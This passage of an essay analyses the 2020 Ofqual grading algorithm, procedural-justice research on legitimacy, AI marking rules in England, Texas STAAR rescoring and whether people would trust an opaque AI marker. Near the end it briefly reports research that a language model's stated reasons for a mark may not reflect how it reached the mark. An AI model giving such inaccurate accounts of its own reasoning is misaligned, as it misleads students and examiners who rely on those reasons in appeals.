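Ofqual had tested eleven versions of its model, so it could also have run several of them on the 2020 data and marked as doubtful any grade that differed between versions, much as Cooper and colleagues do. This would still have missed some students, because all eleven versions predicted a spread of grades for each school. A brilliant student at a school with no history of top grades might have received the same low grade from every version. To find these students, Ofqual needed to compare the calculated grade with the teacher grade and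 the student's own GCSEs.

Ofqual could plausibly have arranged a review of the roughly 25,000 A-level grades that the process lowered by two grades or more, since schools challenged about 330,000 grades in 2024. Reviewers would have needed coursework or mock papers, and probably several weeks, so Ofqual would have had to plan the review in the spring. It would still have missed most students who lost a single grade.

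For those students, Ofqual could have sent universities both the teacher grade and the calculated grade, and allowed appeals based on a student's work. Before results day, the Royal Statistical Society suggested that universities might consider a student's earlier achievements when the predicted and estimated grades were far apart. Universities would have had to make many more decisions in a few days, and students with generous teachers would have gained an advantage.

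Predicting grades from each student's earlier exams instead of the school's record would have solved less than many critics assumed. The models that Wyness and colleagues built used earlier exams, and they also underpredicted the results of pupils from poorer families. Some of the students with the strongest complaints in 2020 might have had the same complaint about a model of this kind.

No method could have determined how each student would have done in the missing exam. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual accepted that no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups. Even in large groups, nobody could know which students would have had a bad day.

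Better statistics also could not have settled how much the national target was worth. In Roger Taylor's example, 1,000 students each had an 80% chance of an A. Giving them all an A would produce about 200 wrong grades. Giving out the usual 800 As would produce about 320 if nothing distinguished the students, with 160 wrongly given Bs and 160 wrongly given As. Somebody had to decide whether stable national results justified the extra 120 errors.

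## What makes the public accept or reject an automated judgment?

In 2020 ministers and Ofqual decided that stable national results justified the extra errors, and the public rejected the grades within days. Exams disappoint people every year, so disappointment alone doesn't explain the rejection. A learner driver who fails a test may be furious but rarely concludes that the examiner had no right to decide. Social scientists call acceptance of that right "legitimacy", and it is separate from satisfaction with the result. A student whose grade the model had raised could be delighted and still think that a formula based on other people's results should not have set it.

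Any exam that tells students apart will leave some of them dissatisfied, so an exam board depends on legitimacy.

### Voice, reasons and correction

Much of what psychologists know about legitimacy comes from studies of courts and the police. *Procedural Justice* (1975), by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, reports experiments with simulated disputes. People thought a procedure fairer when they could present their own side, even if they lost. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). The residents' view of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

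People apparently value a hearing for its own sake, not only because it might help them win. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. This suggests that an institution can also make a bad decision look fairer by holding a consultation that can't change it.

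In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six tests of a fair procedure. It should treat people consistently, avoid bias, use accurate information, allow correction, consider everyone affected and meet ordinary ethical standards. Outsiders can't easily check whether a model is right 60% or 70% of the time. But a student can tell whether anyone listened to her, whether the reason for her grade concerns her own work, and whether somebody will correct a mistake, and the 2020 grades did badly on all three.

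This research doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for a hearing. It may also apply less well to exams, because people who meet a judge or a police officer care about courtesy, whereas students never meet their examiners.

### The statistics regulator's review

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) is the fullest official account of how the 2020 models lost public confidence. It covers England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The regulator had said in *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020) that it would not judge government policy or individual students' results.

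The regulator said the teams in all four countries had acted with honesty and integrity. The teams had given schools detailed guidance on what data to send, analysed the results for many groups, and worked hard to explain the process to the public.

Its main criticism was that the teams had been too confident that a model could predict a single grade for each student in each subject while holding national standards steady and not disadvantaging any group. They had not fully explained how uncertain the grades were and, as the Royal Statistical Society had complained, too few outside experts had seen the method in advance. Where the teams tested whether people would accept the approach, they mostly asked about how grades would be calculated and not about the effect on individuals.

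They also checked results mainly in aggregate and relied on appeals to deal with individual cases. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought the outcry over students whose grades were far below their teachers' estimates was predictable, and that someone should have looked at those cases first. Even the group checks didn't reassure people, and many believed that poorer students had lost out, although the gaps between them and richer students had not widened. The regulator considered this belief a key cause of the anger.

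It advises public bodies commissioning a model to ask, before anyone builds it, whether a model is the right approach and whether people would accept its results even if they were "right". The developers should publish the model's limitations, test its acceptability with everyone affected, and decide when and on what grounds people can appeal. It should also be clear which decisions ministers make and which the developers make.

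In *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* (2021), the Royal Statistical Society described a choice that nobody had put to the public. The regulators could adjust individual students' grades, which would control grade inflation but depart further from teachers' judgments. Or they could use statistics to find schools with unusual grades and query them, which would allow more inflation but change fewer individual grades. The Society thought the second option could have been lawful and fair.

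A public debate about that choice would have given students a voice while it could still make a difference. But the review can't show that this would have saved the results, because all four models failed and it had no successful one to compare them with. The review team later wrote in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) that a backlash is a risk "regardless of how 'right' the algorithm may be".

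The regulator also worried that public bodies would now avoid useful models. In January 2021 Gavin Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

### What people tell researchers

Soon after the reversal, YouGov polled about 2,000 UK adults for BCS, the professional body for computing. It found that 53% trusted no organisation to use algorithms to make decisions about them, and only 7% trusted the education sector to do so. A single poll taken just after a scandal can't show how much the scandal changed people's minds.

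Experiments can separate the objections. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), Meyer, Kim and colleagues asked 358 American adults about predictive multiplicity. Each read about one use of AI, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax or upgrading airline passengers, and rated the model's fairness on seven-point scales. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but disagreed with the first on some cases, and rated the first model again.

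The average ratings hardly changed. Belief that the model would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while belief that using the model was appropriate rose by 0.13. Cavus overstates this result by citing the study as evidence that people routinely see such disagreement as fundamentally unfair.

Participants did care about what happens when the models disagree. Meyer and colleagues offered them pairs of solutions. They chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when one was offered, but a random decision only 27.9% of the time. The preference for a human was stronger when the stakes were high, and most participants had suggested one before they saw any options. These preferences conflict with the advice of the philosophers and computer scientists who recommend lotteries. Participants usually preferred even sticking with the first model to a random decision, although an arbitrary model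 and a coin toss are much the same for someone who is judged only once.

An important limit of the study is that Meyer and colleagues never told participants that their own result depended on which model somebody had picked. They suspect that telling them would have lowered the ratings. The students who protested in 2020 were in that position.

People don't always prefer human judgment. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People changed their answers more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people. They were getting help with an estimate, though, which is easier to accept than a judgment about oneself.

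A little control also makes people more tolerant of an algorithm's mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who watched an algorithm make errors became reluctant to use it, even after seeing it beat a human forecaster. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them a model's forecasts. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but about three quarters did when they could adjust them slightly.

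Those participants were using a model, whereas a student is judged by one. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues came closer to the student's position in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), where 267 people assessed imaginary loan decisions made by an algorithm. Participants considered the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the decision. Explanations improved their view of the information the applicant received. Human oversight made no detectable difference. This does not necessarily contradict Meyer and colleagues, whose participants wanted a human to make the decision, because an overseer might only watch.

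### Ofqual and AI marking

In England an exam board may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. One reason is that Ofqual's rules describe an assessor as "a person", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. Ofqual (2024) also gave the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency as reasons.

In *Using AI in marking* (January 2026), Ofqual described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for checking human marks and training examiners. Ofqual published a new version of its policy on 16 July, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

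Better technology could remove the objections about accuracy and bias, but not the requirement for a person. Ofqual defends that requirement by calling qualifications a social contract. Students work for years expecting a trained examiner to read their answers, and even an AI marker that outperformed every examiner would break that expectation. An exam board could change the expectation by giving students notice before their courses begin, which Ofqual had no chance to do in 2020.

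The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* puts the opposing case. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. It describes a project in which AI marked tens of thousands of answers and agreed with carefully checked benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, with people reviewing the answers where the system's confidence was lower. That rate is impressive, but it would be much less surprising for short factual answers than for essays, and the association doesn't say which kind these were.

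### The argument in universities

Students in England and Wales can complain to an ombudsman about how their university treated them, but the ombudsman can't consider matters of academic judgment. Jim Dickinson argued in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026) that universities may lose this protection if they let AI mark students' work. The protection exists because an expert has read the work and formed a view, so a student who can't dispute the view itself can still dispute whether anybody formed one.

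Universities usually answer that an academic will check the AI's mark and approve it. Dickinson doubts that this check achieves much, because a mark already on the page becomes the default. He cites an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten. Some believed the mark came from a colleague and others believed it came from an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave marks 22% further from the right one than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too high, both groups corrected it equally well.

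The American admissions officers did not simply follow their scores, which shows that people don't always defer to a score, but they had much more information to go on. A lecturer with 80 scripts that already have marks is more likely to let a harsh mark stand.

The academic would avoid the problem by marking the work without seeing the AI's mark, but this would save no time. To save time, a university has to let the academic think less, which makes it harder to call the result academic judgment.

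Dickinson also reports that students surveyed about AI marking tend to oppose it vehemently. He gives this little weight because the questions rarely mention whether a human would be involved or whether marking would become more consistent.

### Rescoring in Texas

In December 2023, Texas introduced an automated scoring engine for written answers in its state school tests, called STAAR. The state's education agency built the engine from thousands of answers that people had scored. Zeros on writing questions spiked in the first round, which the agency attributed to causes other than the engine, including the large number of students retaking the test.

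Texas schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer, and their requests have risen quickly (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that schools made 2,758 requests for reading in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

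Roughly 21% of requests succeeded in 2026, down from about 31% in 2025. The number of requests grew faster than the number of mistakes found, which suggests that schools had begun to distrust the scores in general. They also had a reason to request rescoring even when it was unlikely to succeed, because test results count towards the A–F ratings that the state gives schools. Rescoring raised the ratings of 11 districts and campuses this year (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

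Of the scores that reviewers raised, the computer had given 58% and people 42%. People review only about a quarter of all scores. If they were the original scorers for roughly that share, reviewers raised a larger share of human scores than of computer scores. This suggests that schools' distrust of the computer isn't simply a response to its error rate. It doesn't prove that the computer is the better marker, since people may get the harder answers and schools chose which scores to challenge.

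Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025. A teacher noticed that some scores didn't match her students' essays, and the state's testing contractor eventually rescored about 1,400 essays that its AI system had marked wrongly. Both states could correct their errors because people could read what the students had written.

### Would people accept a better marker that gives no reasons?

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) considers an AI marker that is accurate enough to convince experts but would "fundamentally not be understandable to students and the public". She thinks such a marker would put trust at risk, though she doesn't claim that AI marking must damage it.

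John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold AI systems to a double standard, since human decision-makers are about as opaque and nobody can fully explain how they reach a judgment. Jocelyn Maclure replied in 2021 that institutions make up for human opacity. Exam boards, for example, train examiners, check their marking and hear appeals. Maclure's reply is a good reason to give an AI marker similar safeguards, but a weaker reason to have a person mark first.

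A language model can also give reasons for a mark when asked. Williamson cites research showing that these reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at the mark, so they can't rule out a hidden bias. They could still be useful in an appeal. If the stated reason is that a student left out a cause of the First World War, and she can point to that cause in her third paragraph, she has good grounds for a higher mark however the model reached its score.

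Ordinary exams suggest that people can accept a system without fully understanding it. The Office for Statistics Regulation noted that the statistics behind grade boundaries may not be well understood, yet the public has confidence in them because they are familiar. Most students never see an examiner's reasons, but they know that a person read their answers and that their school can ask for a review.

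None of these experiments gave students real grades from a marker they knew to be more accurate than a human, so any prediction about whether people would accept one is partly a guess. The findings on contesting decisions make it likely that many people would, if they could have a person recheck the work. Without that option, they would have to trust an accuracy figure, and aggregate figures persuaded hardly anyone in 2020.

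But a right to human review could make grades less accurate. Suppose an AI marker gives the right grade 90% of the time and a human examiner 75%. If a new human mark replaces the AI's whenever a student appeals, appeals improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than a quarter of those cases. An exam board could reduce this risk by letting reviewers change a mark only when they find a definite error, as reviewers of human marking in England already do.
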